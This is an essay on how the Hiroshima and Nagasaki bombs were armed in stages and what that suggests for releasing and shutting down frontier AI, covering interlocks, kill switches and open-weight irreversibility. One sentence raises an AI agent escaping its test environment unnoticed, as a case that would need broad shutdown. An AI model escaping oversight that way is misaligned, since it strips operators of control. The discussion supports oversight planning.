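# The arming of the Hiroshima bomb as a precedent for activating and shutting down frontier AI systems

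## Interlocks, arming and kill switches: the basic ideas

Little Boy, the uranium bomb that the United States dropped on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, could not explode when its aircraft took off. The crew armed it in stages during the flight. In one stage, they swapped green electrical plugs that blocked the firing signal for red ones that let it through. Companies that develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, now also bring dangerous capabilities into use in stages. Their staff test a model before outsiders can use it, and access often widens gradually after that. American policymakers have proposed that AI systems should have a kill switch, according to *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 briefing by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

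To judge whether a procedure that kept a bomb harmless until it was airborne can guide the release of dangerous AI capabilities, we first need to define some terms. People use "safety switch", "lock" and "kill switch" loosely for devices that do different jobs, and a device that does one of those jobs perfectly may be useless for the others.

### Interlocks, locks and kill switches

An interlock prevents accidental activation by keeping a hazardous function off until a stated condition holds. A microwave oven door is a household example. According to *Microwave Ovens*, a consumer guide from the US Food and Drug Administration, federal rules require every oven to have two independent interlocks that cut off the microwaves the moment someone releases the latch or opens the door. A separate monitor must stop the oven if either interlock fails. These interlocks don't restrict who can use the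 oven, so anyone who shuts the door can run it.

A lock, such as a car's key system, prevents unauthorised activation. US federal regulations (eCFR) require a starting system that prevents normal activation of the engine when the key is out. It must also prevent steering, forward movement under the car's own power, or both. The rule is meant to prevent theft, and it does not stop an owner who has the key from starting the engine in a closed garage.

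A kill switch stops something that is already running. Many small motorboats have one, usually worked by a cord that ties the driver's life jacket to the controls. If the driver goes overboard, the cord pulls free and the engine stops. Without a kill switch, a boat may keep going with nobody in control, and some runaway boats have circled back and struck people in the water, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Life Jackets and Engine Cut-Off Switches* (2026).

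One device can do two of these jobs. A microwave's door interlock also works as a kind of kill switch, because opening the door during cooking stops the oven. Engineers still write separate requirements for each function. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard for emergency stops on industrial machines, requires that a single human action trigger the stop, that the stop be available at all times, and that it override every other operation. But ISO does not count an emergency stop as a way to prevent unexpected start-up, and it forbids designers to use one as a substitute for other safeguards.

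The US military makes a similar distinction between interlocks and locks. The Department of Defense's directive *DoD Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2013) sets four standards for nuclear weapon systems. One requires measures against inadvertent arming, launching or releasing, in normal conditions and in credible accidents. Another requires measures against deliberate arming, launching or releasing without proper orders. The other two cover physical security and weapons involved in accidents. The permissive action link, a coded lock that keeps a weapon unusable without authorisation from higher command, helps meet the standard on deliberate acts. Sandia National Laboratories developed these locks, and its announcement of a weapons safety documentary, *Always/Never*, describes them as a barrier against an unauthorised person who already has a weapon. The locks do not protect against accidents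 such as fires. The directive defines "prevent" as minimising the possibility of an event, without absolute assurance that it will not happen.

Kill switches play little part in this scheme. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear matters, lists a command disablement system, which lets people deliberately make certain warheads inoperable. But this has to be done before the weapon detonates, because nobody can halt a nuclear explosion partway. An AI model may run for months, so there is usually still something to stop.

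Deciding exactly what to stop is harder. ISO says an emergency stop should be designed so that the person who presses it need not weigh the consequences first. Feldgoise and colleagues describe nearly the opposite situation for AI. Operators could intervene at many levels, from the chips and data centres that run a model to the networks through which it acts, and the action at each level could be narrow or broad. They could block one internet address or many, or disconnect one chip or a whole data centre. The organisation with technical control at a given level may not be the one that built the model. Whoever gives the order has to know where the incident is coming from, which intervention would end it with the least disruption, and whom to call.

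### Arming, safing and fail-safe

Arming means removing the barriers that keep a weapon from working. The Department of Defense directive defines it as readying a weapon so that the signal from its fuze will operate the firing system. An armed bomb may never explode, but less has to happen to set it off than before it was armed.

Safing reverses arming by returning an armed or partly armed weapon to a state in which it cannot work. In its design criteria for nuclear weapon systems, the Department of the Air Force (2023) considers a weapon safe if even the final irreversible action would not cause a nuclear detonation. The same glossary defines "safe state" more strictly than everyday usage does, requiring that people can prove both the system's present condition and the process that led to it. A weapon that is probably harmless therefore does not qualify if nobody can account for its recent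 handling.

The Air Force criteria also require several of the steps before use to be reversible, including authorising the weapon, pre-arming a bomb and unlocking the mechanism that releases it from the aircraft. (Pre-arming sets the weapon up so that later steps such as arming or release will start the sequence towards detonation.) A crew can therefore get close to using a weapon and still back out. Reversibility makes staged activation, in which each step towards use depends on a stated condition, much more useful, because finding a problem at the fourth stage helps little if the crew cannot undo the third.

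In a fail-safe design, a fault or loss of power leaves the system in its harmless state. The monitor in a microwave oven is an example, because it leaves the oven unable to heat if an interlock breaks. The boat's lanyard is also fail-safe against at least one kind of fault, since the engine stops if the cord comes loose by accident. Designers have to know in advance which state is harmless. For a bomb, the harmless outcome is clearly a dud. The choice is less simple for a computing service that many people depend on because, as Feldgoise and colleagues point out, a broader shutdown may cause more collateral disruption.

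### The always/never requirement

According to the Department of Defense handbook, a US nuclear weapon must always detonate on its intended target when the President authorises it, and must never detonate in any other environment or for any other reason. Insiders call this the always/never rule. Sandia National Laboratories lists accident, equipment failure, human mistake and malicious intent among the things the "never" half must guard against, so it requires both interlocks and locks.

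*One in a Million, Given the Accident*, a paper by the Sandia systems engineer Weaver, explains the mechanical reason the two halves conflict. Any feature that prevents accidental or unauthorised use must stop blocking the weapon when use is authorised. If it sticks, the weapon fails, so each added barrier is one more part that can make an authorised launch fail.

Suppose, for illustration, that a barrier gives way in one accident out of 100 and opens correctly on 99 orders out of 100. If *n* such barriers fail independently of one another, the chance that all of them give way in an accident is 0.01ⁿ, and the chance that all of them open on command is 0.99ⁿ. Adding a second barrier cuts the accidental risk from one in 100 to one in 10,000, while reliability falls only from 99 per cent to about 98. But each added barrier lowers reliability further, and a weapon with ten barriers would fail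 to work almost one time in ten.

A second barrier still has to open on command, but it adds less safety than the formula predicts because barriers seldom fail independently. Donnell (2011), in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*, warns that fire, crushing, shock and stray electricity can all occur in a single accident, and that designers should assume they will occur together or in the worst possible order. A crash that defeats one barrier may well defeat the other.

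Weaver calls the trade-off between safety and reliability "perceived", which is partly right. The military needs high reliability only in the conditions it expects in service, but it needs safety in accidents too. Nobody wants a bomb to work in the wreckage of a burning aircraft, so designers can make severe damage disable it permanently without losing any of the reliability that "always" requires. The conflict remains in ordinary conditions, where the same weapon must be both ready and inert. According to the Department of Defense handbook, designers weigh safety features against performance, and although all US warheads meet the basic safety criteria, not every type has every available feature.

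The people who handle the weapons must also meet this rule. Milan's *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* reproduces a passage from the political scientist Scott Sagan's 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*. In it, Sagan credits the phrase "always/never dilemma" to Peter Feaver and argues that American commanders "have been asked to do the impossible". They had to be able to strike a huge variety of targets at any time, even after a nuclear attack, and never have a serious accident or an unauthorised use. Sagan thinks they did worse at this than the public knew, but better than anyone had a right to expect. He attributes the problems to the limits of what organisations can do rather than to incompetence.

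AI developers face a milder version of the same pressure. A filter strict enough to block every dangerous request will also block some harmless ones that customers are paying to have answered.

### How a frontier model reaches its users

A frontier model begins with training, in which computers adjust an enormous set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well on its training material. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the release of advanced models, says the weights capture what the model has learned. Weights stored on a disk do nothing until a computer runs them to produce answers or actions, a process called inference. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can do this.

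The developer's own staff normally run the model first, partly to test it for dangerous capabilities. The comparison with a bomb starts to weaken here, because ground crews could inspect Little Boy without exploding it, but researchers have few ways to find out what a model will do other than running it. Its capabilities are therefore active from the first test. Protection at that stage comes from limits on who may use the model and which other systems it can reach.

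Wider access comes in degrees. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) sets them out with examples:

| Level of access | What an outsider can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted access | Use the model through a particular application | Midjourney v7 |
| Access for other software | Send requests from one's own programs | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
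| Access with fine-tuning | Also adjust the model for particular needs | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Open weights | Download the model and run it anywhere | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 |

The last step in the table is the largest, because at every level above it the weights stay on computers controlled by the developer or a company working for it. Users send requests to those computers and receive answers, but they never hold the model, so the host can refuse their next request. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching access to risk, lists what a host can do after launch: monitor usage, limit its rate, detect and investigate abuse, revoke a customer's access, update the safeguards, or discontinue the model. Several of these measures are locks, and the power to discontinue the model is a kill switch.

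Open release gives all of that up for every copy that someone downloads. The new holder can retrain the model for another purpose, remove its safety mechanisms, connect it to tools that let it act on its own, and pass it on, without the developer's help or even its knowledge. A developer who regrets the decision can take down its own download page, which does nothing about the copies already made. Hence the rule in the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) that release runs in one direction: a developer can open a closed model later, but cannot close an open one. (Most such models are "open-weight" and not open source in the full sense, because the developer keeps back the training data and the software used in training. That makes no difference to whether anyone can recall them.)

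Withdrawing hosted access does not undo what users have already done with the model's answers, and it works only as long as nobody else has a copy of the weights. Blocking customer access alone may also fail to stop an AI agent that has escaped its test environment without its operator noticing. Feldgoise and colleagues expect such a case to need broader measures and more coordination.

In the Air Force's terms, opening a hosted service is a reversible operation, while publishing the weights is the final irreversible action. Any interlock has to come before that point to work, which is why *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) emphasizes what developers do before they publish. The stakes have risen as open models have improved. When OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025, the model scored only 1.2 percentage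 points below the company's best closed model on a test of hands-on knowledge relevant to biological weapons.

Part of the case for open weights is that nobody can recall them, so no company can take a model away from a hospital, a laboratory or a speaker of a neglected language. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* counts private use, independent auditing and less dependence on a few providers among the benefits. It proposes dividing models into tiers by capability, allowing open release for the lower tiers and ruling it out for the highest. *Beyond the Binary* also favours tiers, but makes openness depend on demonstrated safety and the risks of the setting, so even quite capable models could qualify for open release.

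## The Hiroshima mission: how Little Boy was armed in flight

### The danger at take-off

The aircraft that bombed Hiroshima took off from Tinian, a small island in the Marianas that the United States had made one of its main bases for air raids on Japan. The B-29s there often crashed on take-off. They were so heavily loaded with fuel and bombs that some ran out of runway before they could fly, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Checklist for Loading Charge in Little Boy Aboard Enola Gay*.

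The Enola Gay, the B-29 that carried Little Boy, was 15,000 pounds over the usual weight limit for take-off, according to *Atomic Mission* (Correll, 2010). Its pilot, Colonel Paul Tibbets, wanted as much speed as possible before leaving the ground, so he held the aircraft down until little more than 100 feet of the 8,500-foot runway remained.

Norman Ramsey, a physicist and the deputy head of the Los Alamos team on Tinian, watched several crashes during his stay. Later in August he described them in a letter to J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, which had designed the bomb. *We all aged ten years until the plane cleared the island* (Wellerstein, 2012) quotes much of the letter. Ramsey had timed a petrol fire that burned for more than twenty minutes, and he reported that half a dozen fire engines had no effect on such a fire. One night four bombers in a row crashed,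 and commanders called off a raid by 100 aircraft after only 30 had taken off. That is more than one crash for every ten attempts, although the cancellation suggests that the night was unusually bad.

Fire was a particular danger for Little Boy because it was a gun-type bomb, in which an ordinary propellant charge, like the one that fires an artillery shell, started the nuclear explosion. Burning fuel might ignite that charge without any signal from the crew. The aircraft would then be at the end of a runway on a crowded base, with its crew aboard and hundreds of other bombers nearby.

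### The proposal to load the gun in the air

The Weapons Committee at Los Alamos, which Ramsey chaired, had already discussed the danger of an accidental explosion at some length. Ramsey (1945), in *Dangers from Accidental Detonations*, reported its conclusions to Oppenheimer on 9 July, a month before the mission and a week before the first nuclear test. He wrote that the committee had done what it could to make an accident unlikely, given a tight schedule and a very new device. He added that a small chance remained, and that a large nuclear explosion could knock out much of an important forward base.

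The members agreed unanimously that one of the more serious dangers was a take-off crash followed by a fire that could set off the gun. Francis Birch, the naval officer and geophysicist who would lead the Little Boy assembly team on Tinian, recommended that the crew load the gun in flight. The bomb would then leave the ground without its propellant charge, so a fire on the runway could not set off the gun. Birch assured the committee that the job could be simple enough for the gain in safety to outweigh "the small loss in reliability", and the committee agreed.

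This was an early case of the always/never problem, and the committee settled it by judgement. Ramsey gave no figures, so let *p* be the chance of a take-off crash whose fire would set off a loaded bomb, and let *q* be the chance that the crew fails to load the gun properly in flight. Birch's plan to load in flight is better whenever *p* multiplied by the harm of a nuclear explosion at the base is greater than *q* multiplied by the harm of a failed mission.

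From the American point of view, a failure to arm the bomb in flight, even one that nobody noticed, would have been a much smaller loss than a nuclear explosion on Tinian. If the crew could not insert the charge, they would probably know within minutes, and they could bring the bomb home and try again another day. An unnoticed mistake would have been worse, because the bomb might then have fallen on Japan without exploding. Birch could therefore have been too optimistic about how simple the task was and still have been right to recommend arming the bomb in flight.

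In the memo, the committee also asked for someone to tell General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, that a risk of accidental explosion remained. Ramsey wrote that people who knew about the danger should make the decision to use the bomb "in its present form." Loading in flight dealt with the risk of a crash on take-off, but an accident could also happen in other ways. The committee left it to the person in charge to decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

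### The flight, stage by stage

William "Deak" Parsons, a US Navy captain and ordnance specialist, had to carry out Birch's idea. He ran Project Alberta, the Los Alamos group that prepared the bombs for combat, and he was to fly on the Enola Gay as weaponeer, the officer in charge of the bomb. He had never done the job before, so on the afternoon of 5 August, once ground crews had hoisted Little Boy into the aircraft, he climbed in behind it to practise. Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb* describes him working for two hours by flashlight, balanced on an improvised catwalk above the bomb-bay doors.

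Parsons worked from a written checklist of about ten steps for confirming that the firing signal was blocked, inserting the charge, closing the bomb again, and clearing away the tools and catwalk. The first check was a safety rule that served as an interlock. It barred him from opening the bomb until he had made sure that the green plugs, which blocked the firing signal, were in place.

Loading in flight also created a new way for the mission to fail, and it nearly failed that way before take-off. According to Correll, the flight engineer, Wyatt Duzenbury, found two containers on the catwalk during his inspection that night and meant to remove them. Nobody had told him that they held Parsons's tools and the propellant charge. Then he went to look at some bright lights outside, where film crews were setting up to record the departure on Groves's orders, and he never went back for the containers.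 If he had removed them, the Enola Gay might have left Tinian with a bomb that Parsons could not complete. Birch's "small loss in reliability" covered this kind of failure, though probably nobody on the committee foresaw this version of it.

The Enola Gay took off at 02:45 on 6 August, Tinian time, one hour ahead of Hiroshima. The official mission report, the U.S. Air Force's *Final Report, 509th Gp Special Bombing Mission 13* (1945), lists the Enola Gay and two observation aircraft taking off two minutes apart. At take-off, the charge was still in its container and the green plugs were in the bomb. If the aircraft had crashed and burned, the fire could have set off the charge, but it could not have fired the gun because the charge was outside it.

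According to the log Parsons kept during the flight, he began loading at 03:00 and finished at 03:15. Second Lieutenant Morris Jeppson, the electronics test officer, held the flashlight and handed him tools. Parsons called out each step over the intercom, and the crew radioed his progress to Brigadier General Thomas Farrell, Groves's deputy on Tinian. Other accounts differ by a few minutes on when the work started and ended.

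Where Parsons began putting in the charge matters more than the exact minute. In *Hiroshima Log of the Enola Gay*, the navigator, Van Kirk (1945), recorded the aircraft at the northern tip of Saipan at 02:55. Saipan, next to Tinian, was also a B-29 base. If both logs are right, Parsons started only after the aircraft had passed the last crowded American island it would reach for several hours. An accident from then on would have killed the crew, and perhaps the crews of the aircraft behind them, but no one on the ground.

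For the next four and a quarter hours, the green plugs were the main barrier against an electrical fault sending a firing signal to the bomb, which could now detonate. Jeppson, 23, had won his seat on the flight in a coin toss, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Morris ‘Dick’ Jeppson dies at 87*. He spent much of these hours at a panel in the crew compartment, checking the bomb's circuits. The plugs isolated the test equipment from the bomb's firing system, so he could look for faults without risking an explosion.

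Little Boy was fully armed only after Jeppson had replaced the green plugs with red ones, as the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History states. Several accounts misleadingly describe the bomb as armed once Parsons had finished loading, when one of the two barriers was still in place. The National Park Service's *Timeline of the Atomic Bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki*, for example, gives the arming time as 03:20.

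The Enola Gay met the two observation aircraft over Iwo Jima at about 06:00 and turned towards Japan. Parsons recorded that the red plugs were in at 07:30. The only remaining barriers to detonation were automatic devices inside the bomb, meant to keep it from exploding after release until the aircraft had time to escape. At 07:41 the aircraft began its climb to bombing height. A weather aircraft reported clear skies over Hiroshima at 08:24, the bombing run began at 09:12, and the bomb left the aircraft shortly after 09:15, or 08:15 in Hiroshima. The Atomic Heritage Foundation's *From Operational History of the 509th Bombardment* gives the release as 08:15:17, and other records differ by only a few seconds.

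| Tinian time | Last step taken | What still held the bomb back | Accident guarded against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:45 to 03:00 | Parsons leaves the charge out | Missing charge and green plugs | A crash fire that sets off the bomb on Tinian |
| 03:15 to 07:30 | Parsons loads the charge, helped by Jeppson | Green plugs | An electrical fault that fires the bomb in the aircraft |
| 07:30 to 09:15 | Jeppson puts in the red plugs | Automatic devices in the bomb | An explosion before the aircraft can escape |
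| After 09:15 | The bombardier releases the bomb | The same devices, for less than a minute | An explosion too close to the aircraft |

The order of the steps reflects where people were at risk. The crew left the charge out while the aircraft could still crash on its own base. They kept the green plugs in until after Iwo Jima, the one place on the route where they might have had to land and transfer the bomb to another aircraft. Little Boy flew with red plugs for 1 hour 45 minutes, just over a quarter of the journey to Hiroshima.

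### When the green plugs came out

Accounts differ on that last figure. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's mission timeline puts the change of plugs at 07:15, two hours before release. Manko (2007), in *'Enola Gay' member highlights Air Force past, present*, places it "just before reaching the target area". Jeppson himself also gave a late time, recalling in an interview for Time's *Morris R. Jeppson, 83* that he armed the bomb about half an hour before the drop.

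Parsons's log is better evidence than Jeppson's account, because Parsons wrote it during the flight and Jeppson was remembering events sixty years old. The aircraft's construction also counts against the later time. Dick Daso, a curator at the Smithsonian National Air and Space Museum, told the Los Angeles Times that the bomb bay was not pressurised, so the two men had to return to the cabin after their work there. According to the log, the Enola Gay had levelled off at 32,700 feet by 08:38. To reach the bomb at 08:45, Jeppson would have had to depressurise the cabin and use oxygen equipment in the bomb bay. None of the accounts mentions this. On the Nagasaki flight three days later, the weaponeer also changed the plugs before the crew pressurised the cabin.

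Jeppson's half-hour may come from confusing, over the years, his last test with his last visit to the bomb bay. Testing the electronics was his job, and at 08:47, about 28 minutes before release, Parsons noted that the bomb's electronic fuses had passed their tests. The gap between 07:15 and 07:30 is easier to explain, since one time could refer to the start of the work and the other to its end. Either way, Jeppson made the change before the climb, about as late as the cabin allowed.

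Sources also disagree about who changed the plugs. Invention & Technology reports that Parsons went back to the bomb bay at 07:30 and changed them himself. The log entry doesn't include a name. But Jeppson said he pulled out three green plugs, each about the size of a saltshaker, and put in three red ones. The museum and the Los Angeles Times also credit him. He kept a green plug and a red one as souvenirs and sold them in 2002, after a judge rejected the US government's claim that they were secret. The red one must have been a spare, because the ones he put into the bomb fell with it.

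### Who deserves the credit

In the usual account, Parsons came up with the idea of loading the bomb in flight at the last moment. Correll writes that Parsons watched a B-29 crash and explode on the evening of 4 August and immediately decided to arm the bomb in the air. The National Archives' *Little Boy* also says that Parsons decided to put off the last part of the assembly. Invention & Technology adds that Parsons spoke with Farrell the next day, warning that a crash could "blow up half the island" and proposing to finish the bomb after take-off. When Farrell asked whether he had ever done this before, Parsons said he had not, but that he had all day to try.

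Ramsey's memo shows that this account is incomplete. Birch had made the same proposal, for the same reason, at least four weeks earlier, and a committee had endorsed it unanimously. The museum that publishes the memo points this out, although its page on the checklist still gives the older version. The heading of Parsons's checklist refers to a special fitting for loading the charge in the aircraft, which may also be evidence that someone had prepared for the job before Parsons spent his afternoon in the bomb bay.

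Parsons may not have known about the memo when Ramsey wrote it. Ramsey sent copies to Birch and five other colleagues, but not to Parsons, who was on Tinian from 2 to 13 July, according to Invention & Technology. However, Parsons was back in New Mexico for the nuclear test on 16 July and stayed for about another week, and Ramsey was his deputy. It would be surprising if nobody had mentioned the idea to him. The technical staff had earlier considered the idea without reaching a decision, and adopted it only a few days before the mission.

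Later writers may also have attached crashes from the night before the Nagasaki mission to the more famous Hiroshima one. Invention & Technology puts four crashes on the night of 4 August. Ramsey, in a letter written within weeks of the event and quoted by Wellerstein, put four successive crashes on the night before the Nagasaki take-off. There may have been four on each night, but the matching number makes a mix-up possible. Correll's single crash on 4 August does not depend on this, and seeing it could well have made people determined to carry out a plan they had already talked about.

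The fairest account is that Birch proposed loading in flight, the Weapons Committee approved it, and Ramsey put the case in writing. Parsons revived the plan when it was needed, got Farrell's agreement, learned the procedure in an afternoon and carried it out in a cramped bomb bay at night. The popular version attributes the safety measure to a crash the night before and leaves out the committee's deliberate review of what could go wrong. That omission matters because a team that considers the risk of fire only after a crash is relying on luck.

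### What Groves knew and approved

Groves did not approve of loading the bomb in flight. In his memoir, *Now It Can Be Told*, excerpted in Isegoria's *Visible effects greater than New Mexico tests* (2026), he writes that Parsons decided, with Farrell's approval, to complete the assembly after take-off to reduce the danger from a crash on Tinian. Groves had already opposed the idea because he thought it was unnecessary and very difficult to do in such a small space. He says he learned of the plan only when it was "too late to interfere".

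Groves's two objections correspond to the two risks Birch compared. By calling the step unnecessary, Groves treated the risk of a crash as low enough to accept, but the bombers burning on Tinian's runways were strong evidence against this view. He also called the step difficult, giving more weight than Birch did to the chance that the loading would fail. Duzenbury's near miss with the containers gives this objection some support, though the cause was poor communication on the ground rather than the size of the bomb bay.

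It is less clear whether Groves ever received the warning that the Weapons Committee wanted him to have. He says in his memoir that he had "previously" opposed loading in flight, so someone must have raised it with him. He does not say who did, when, or whether they also told him about the other risks of an accident. Oppenheimer may have passed on Ramsey's memo, or Groves may have heard of the idea another way. The memoir is evidence that he knew of the proposal, but not that he made the informed decision about the remaining danger that Ramsey had asked for.

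Farrell approved the plan even though he knew that Groves, his superior, disliked it, according to Invention & Technology. He, Parsons and Rear Admiral William Purnell were jointly authorized to make decisions about the mission on Tinian. Whether they deliberately kept the plan from Groves depends on when they decided on it. If Parsons first proposed it to Farrell on 5 August, less than a day before take-off, it is unsurprising that Groves heard late. If the technical staff had settled it several days earlier, there was time to ask him. Farrell was able to send messages to Groves in Washington, where his cable reporting that the bomb was ready had arrived on 1 August.

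Parsons and Farrell, who were closest to the danger, in effect overruled Groves because they gave more weight to the risk to the base than to the risk to the mission. If the aircraft crashed, Parsons would be in it and Farrell would be on Tinian. Groves was thousands of miles away and had to answer for whether the bomb worked. This does not prove that he was wrong about the risk, but it helps to explain why capable people who wanted the same mission to succeed weighed it so differently.

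### Turning back

Parsons also had a second checklist, for an emergency landing, which largely reversed the first. It called for confirming that the green plugs were in, opening the bomb, and removing the charge and stowing it safely. The priority was to get the charge out before the plane landed. Parsons marked the last step, closing the bomb again, as one to take only if there was time.

Both lists therefore began with the same check on the green plugs. Before the plug change at 07:30, this check would have been quick. Afterwards, someone would have had to replace the red plugs with the green ones before Parsons could safely start removing the charge. The crew would then have landed with the bomb in the same condition as at take-off, so a crash on landing would have been no more dangerous than one on take-off.

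Groves's orders called for the crew to aim by eye, with radar only as an aid. If clouds hid the target, they were to bring the bomb back, probably to Iwo Jima, because they might not have enough fuel to reach Tinian. Isegoria quotes Groves as wanting to avoid other airfields so that, if there was an accident on landing, people on the ground would know about the special precautions. Jeppson was also to report any problem with the bomb and say whether it was serious enough for them to take the bomb back.

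A spare B-29 waited at Iwo Jima in case the Enola Gay broke down on the way. The base had a loading pit like those on Tinian, so that ground crews could move the bomb from one aircraft to the other, which they had rehearsed with a test bomb in late July. The plan for turning back thus included a place to land, a written procedure and a trained crew. Without these, the checklist would have been of little use, because the crew could have made the bomb safe but would have had nowhere safe to land with it.

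The arming became harder to reverse as the flight went on. Once the Enola Gay had climbed, the crew could not easily get into the bomb bay, and they would probably have had to descend before changing the plugs or removing the charge. Over Japan, descending would have brought them within easier reach of fighters and anti-aircraft guns. Jeppson said of the moment when he put in the red plugs, "From that point on, the bomb was running itself." This is slightly overstated, because the crew could still have chosen to keep the bomb in the aircraft, but much of the control had already passed from them to the machine.

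Little Boy was not completely safe even with the charge out. The staff on Tinian knew they could not make it completely safe, and they accepted loading in flight as a partial safeguard. Wellerstein points out that the bomb could have become an uncontrolled nuclear reactor if it had fallen into salt water. Removing the charge did not prevent this, and a heavily loaded aircraft that failed to climb after taking off from a small island could easily have ended up in the sea.

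### What the procedure did not do

None of the stages was a review of whether to bomb Hiroshima. On 24 July, Groves had drafted the directive for the attack, which the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History describes as the final authorisation, with no further orders to follow. It allowed the use of atomic bombs as soon as they were ready and the weather permitted, and it listed four cities, with Hiroshima first. In the air, the crew checked only whether they could carry out this order successfully and survive. The weather aircraft reported on the clouds, Jeppson reported on the circuits, and Parsons confirmed just before the bombing run that they were approaching the right city.

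None of these checks would have caught a mistake in the reasons for choosing the target, and at least one such mistake got through. American planners believed that Hiroshima was the only city on the list with no Allied prisoners of war. According to Correll, 23 American prisoners were in Hiroshima castle that morning. The crew had no way of finding this out and were not instructed to.

Once the bomb left the aircraft, neither Parsons nor anyone on Tinian could recall it or make it harmless. The emergency checklist, the spare aircraft and the pit at Iwo Jima were useful only while the bomb was on board. It fell for about 43 seconds, during which Tibbets made a steep turn of about 155 degrees to put as much distance as possible between his crew and the explosion.

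None of these precautions protected the people of Hiroshima. Leaving the charge out at takeoff protected Tinian, and the plugs and automatic devices protected the crew. A safer flight also made the bomb more likely to reach the city in working order. The mission's weather check may even have put people there in greater danger. The city sounded an air-raid alert when the weather aircraft appeared, and the all-clear when it left at 07:31 Hiroshima time. The bomb fell 44 minutes later, as people were on their way to work and schoolgirls were clearing buildings to make firebreaks.

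About 280,000 to 290,000 civilians and 43,000 soldiers were in Hiroshima. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History estimates that between 90,000 and 166,000 people died within four months. The city's own count, which includes later deaths from the bomb's effects, is 237,000.

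## The Nagasaki mission and the end of arming by hand

### Why Fat Man left the ground complete

Three days after Hiroshima, a B-29 called Bockscar took off from Tinian with Fat Man, a plutonium bomb of a quite different design. *Near Failure at Nagasaki* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2011) reports that the bomb was too complicated to finish assembling in the air, so ground crews completed it before take-off. Groves confirms in a passage of his memoir, reproduced in Isegoria's *It was Purnell who had first advanced the belief that two bombs* (2026), that they could not make Fat Man safe by leaving part of the assembly unfinished, as Parsons had done with Little Boy.

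The in-flight loading that protected Tinian on 6 August therefore depended on the design of one bomb. Ramsey reported that the Weapons Committee's July recommendation to load in flight also applied only to the gun-type weapon.

Fat Man did still use plugs. Two green ones disabled some of its arming and firing circuits until Commander Frederick Ashworth, the weaponeer on Bockscar, replaced them with red ones soon after take-off. His flight log, reproduced in White Sands Missile Range Museum's *Special Mission 16* (2024), gives take-off at 03:47 and the change of plugs at 04:00, "prior to pressurizing".

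Jeppson had also changed Little Boy's plugs before his crew pressurised the cabin, but the Enola Gay stayed low for almost five hours, so the green plugs could stay in for most of the journey. Storms made Bockscar cruise much higher, at about 17,000 feet, so its green plugs came out after 13 minutes. Its bomb then flew with red plugs for about eight hours, more than four times as long as Little Boy had.

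Ashworth later described flashes of lightning along the route. The crew circled for about 45 minutes waiting for an observation aircraft that never joined them. They then made three runs over Kokura, their first target, under anti-aircraft fire, but never saw the aiming point. By the time they turned for Nagasaki, they had fuel for only one bombing run. According to Groves, a second run would have forced them to ditch in the sea.

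If the Nagasaki crew had needed to land with the bomb still aboard, they could not have used anything like Parsons's emergency checklist. Parsons could have removed Little Boy's charge, but Ashworth could at most have put the green plugs back, and only after making the bomb bay accessible again.

### The warning light

According to the White Sands Missile Range Museum, Lieutenant Philip Barnes, Ashworth's assistant, was making his regular checks of Fat Man during the flight when a white light began to blink rapidly. This meant that the bomb needed only one more signal to explode. Barnes told Ashworth, and the two men looked for the cause using the wiring diagrams. They found that some switches were set incorrectly. After they reset them, the light returned to a slow blink.

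Other versions differ. In Atomic Archive's *The Missions*, the light is red and the cause is a failed switch, which took half an hour to find. Smithsonian Magazine retells Ashworth's story that Barnes woke him from a nap about three hours into the flight. In this version, the men had accidentally flipped two switches while arming the bomb and started the detonation sequence.

Ashworth's log does not mention the light and records only a satisfactory electrical test at 05:00. The most dramatic version also puts Bockscar at 39,000 feet, which is doubtful because it is 9,000 feet above the planned meeting height. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives 39,000 feet as the height of the missing observation aircraft, so someone may have mixed up the two. In all three accounts, though, the trouble lay in one or more switches and the crew corrected it in the air. Two of them attribute it to a wrong setting,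 which makes human error somewhat more likely than a broken part.

If the incident happened about three hours after take-off, the red plugs had been in for well over two hours. At the same point in the Hiroshima flight, Little Boy still had its green plugs, which would have been another barrier if someone had made a similar mistake. On Bockscar, the two men had to find the fault while relying on the bomb's automatic devices to keep it from exploding. Ashworth had the authority to call off the drop if something went wrong with the detonating system, but doing so would not have made the bomb on board any safer.

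### Who accepted the risk at take-off

The technical staff on Tinian argued about what would happen if Bockscar crashed and burned on the runway. According to Groves, they saw a serious chance that a small explosion would scatter plutonium over a wide area of the island. Some also feared a full nuclear explosion. Groves had considered the question during the planning and decided to take the risk, which he, Oppenheimer and his other senior advisers thought negligible. In his memoir, he is clearer about having knowingly accepted this risk than he is about the risk with Little Boy.

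He was less patient with those who raised the matter again just before the mission, and complained of "constant interference" from people acting outside their areas of responsibility. Their fears reached a senior air officer, who asked for a written statement that the aircraft could take off in complete safety "with a fully armed bomb". (Strictly, Fat Man was not fully armed at take-off, because the green plugs were in.) Parsons and Ramsey signed promptly, though with some trepidation, according to Groves.

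Ramsey's letter to Oppenheimer later that month, quoted by Wellerstein, suggests that he did not believe what he had signed. He called the Fat Man take-off his most unpleasant experience since joining the project and wrote that future bombs must be "completely protected against even a slight possibility" of a fire causing a nuclear explosion. The air officer had asked how dangerous the take-off was, but he learned from the signed statement only that two experts were willing to go ahead.

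| | Little Boy, 6 August | Fat Man, 9 August |
|---|---|---|
| State at take-off | Charge left out, green plugs in | Fully assembled, green plugs in |
| Red plugs in | 4 hours 45 minutes after take-off | 13 minutes after take-off |
| Time in flight with red plugs | 1 hour 45 minutes | About 8 hours |
| What the crew could reverse | The plugs and the loading | The plugs only |
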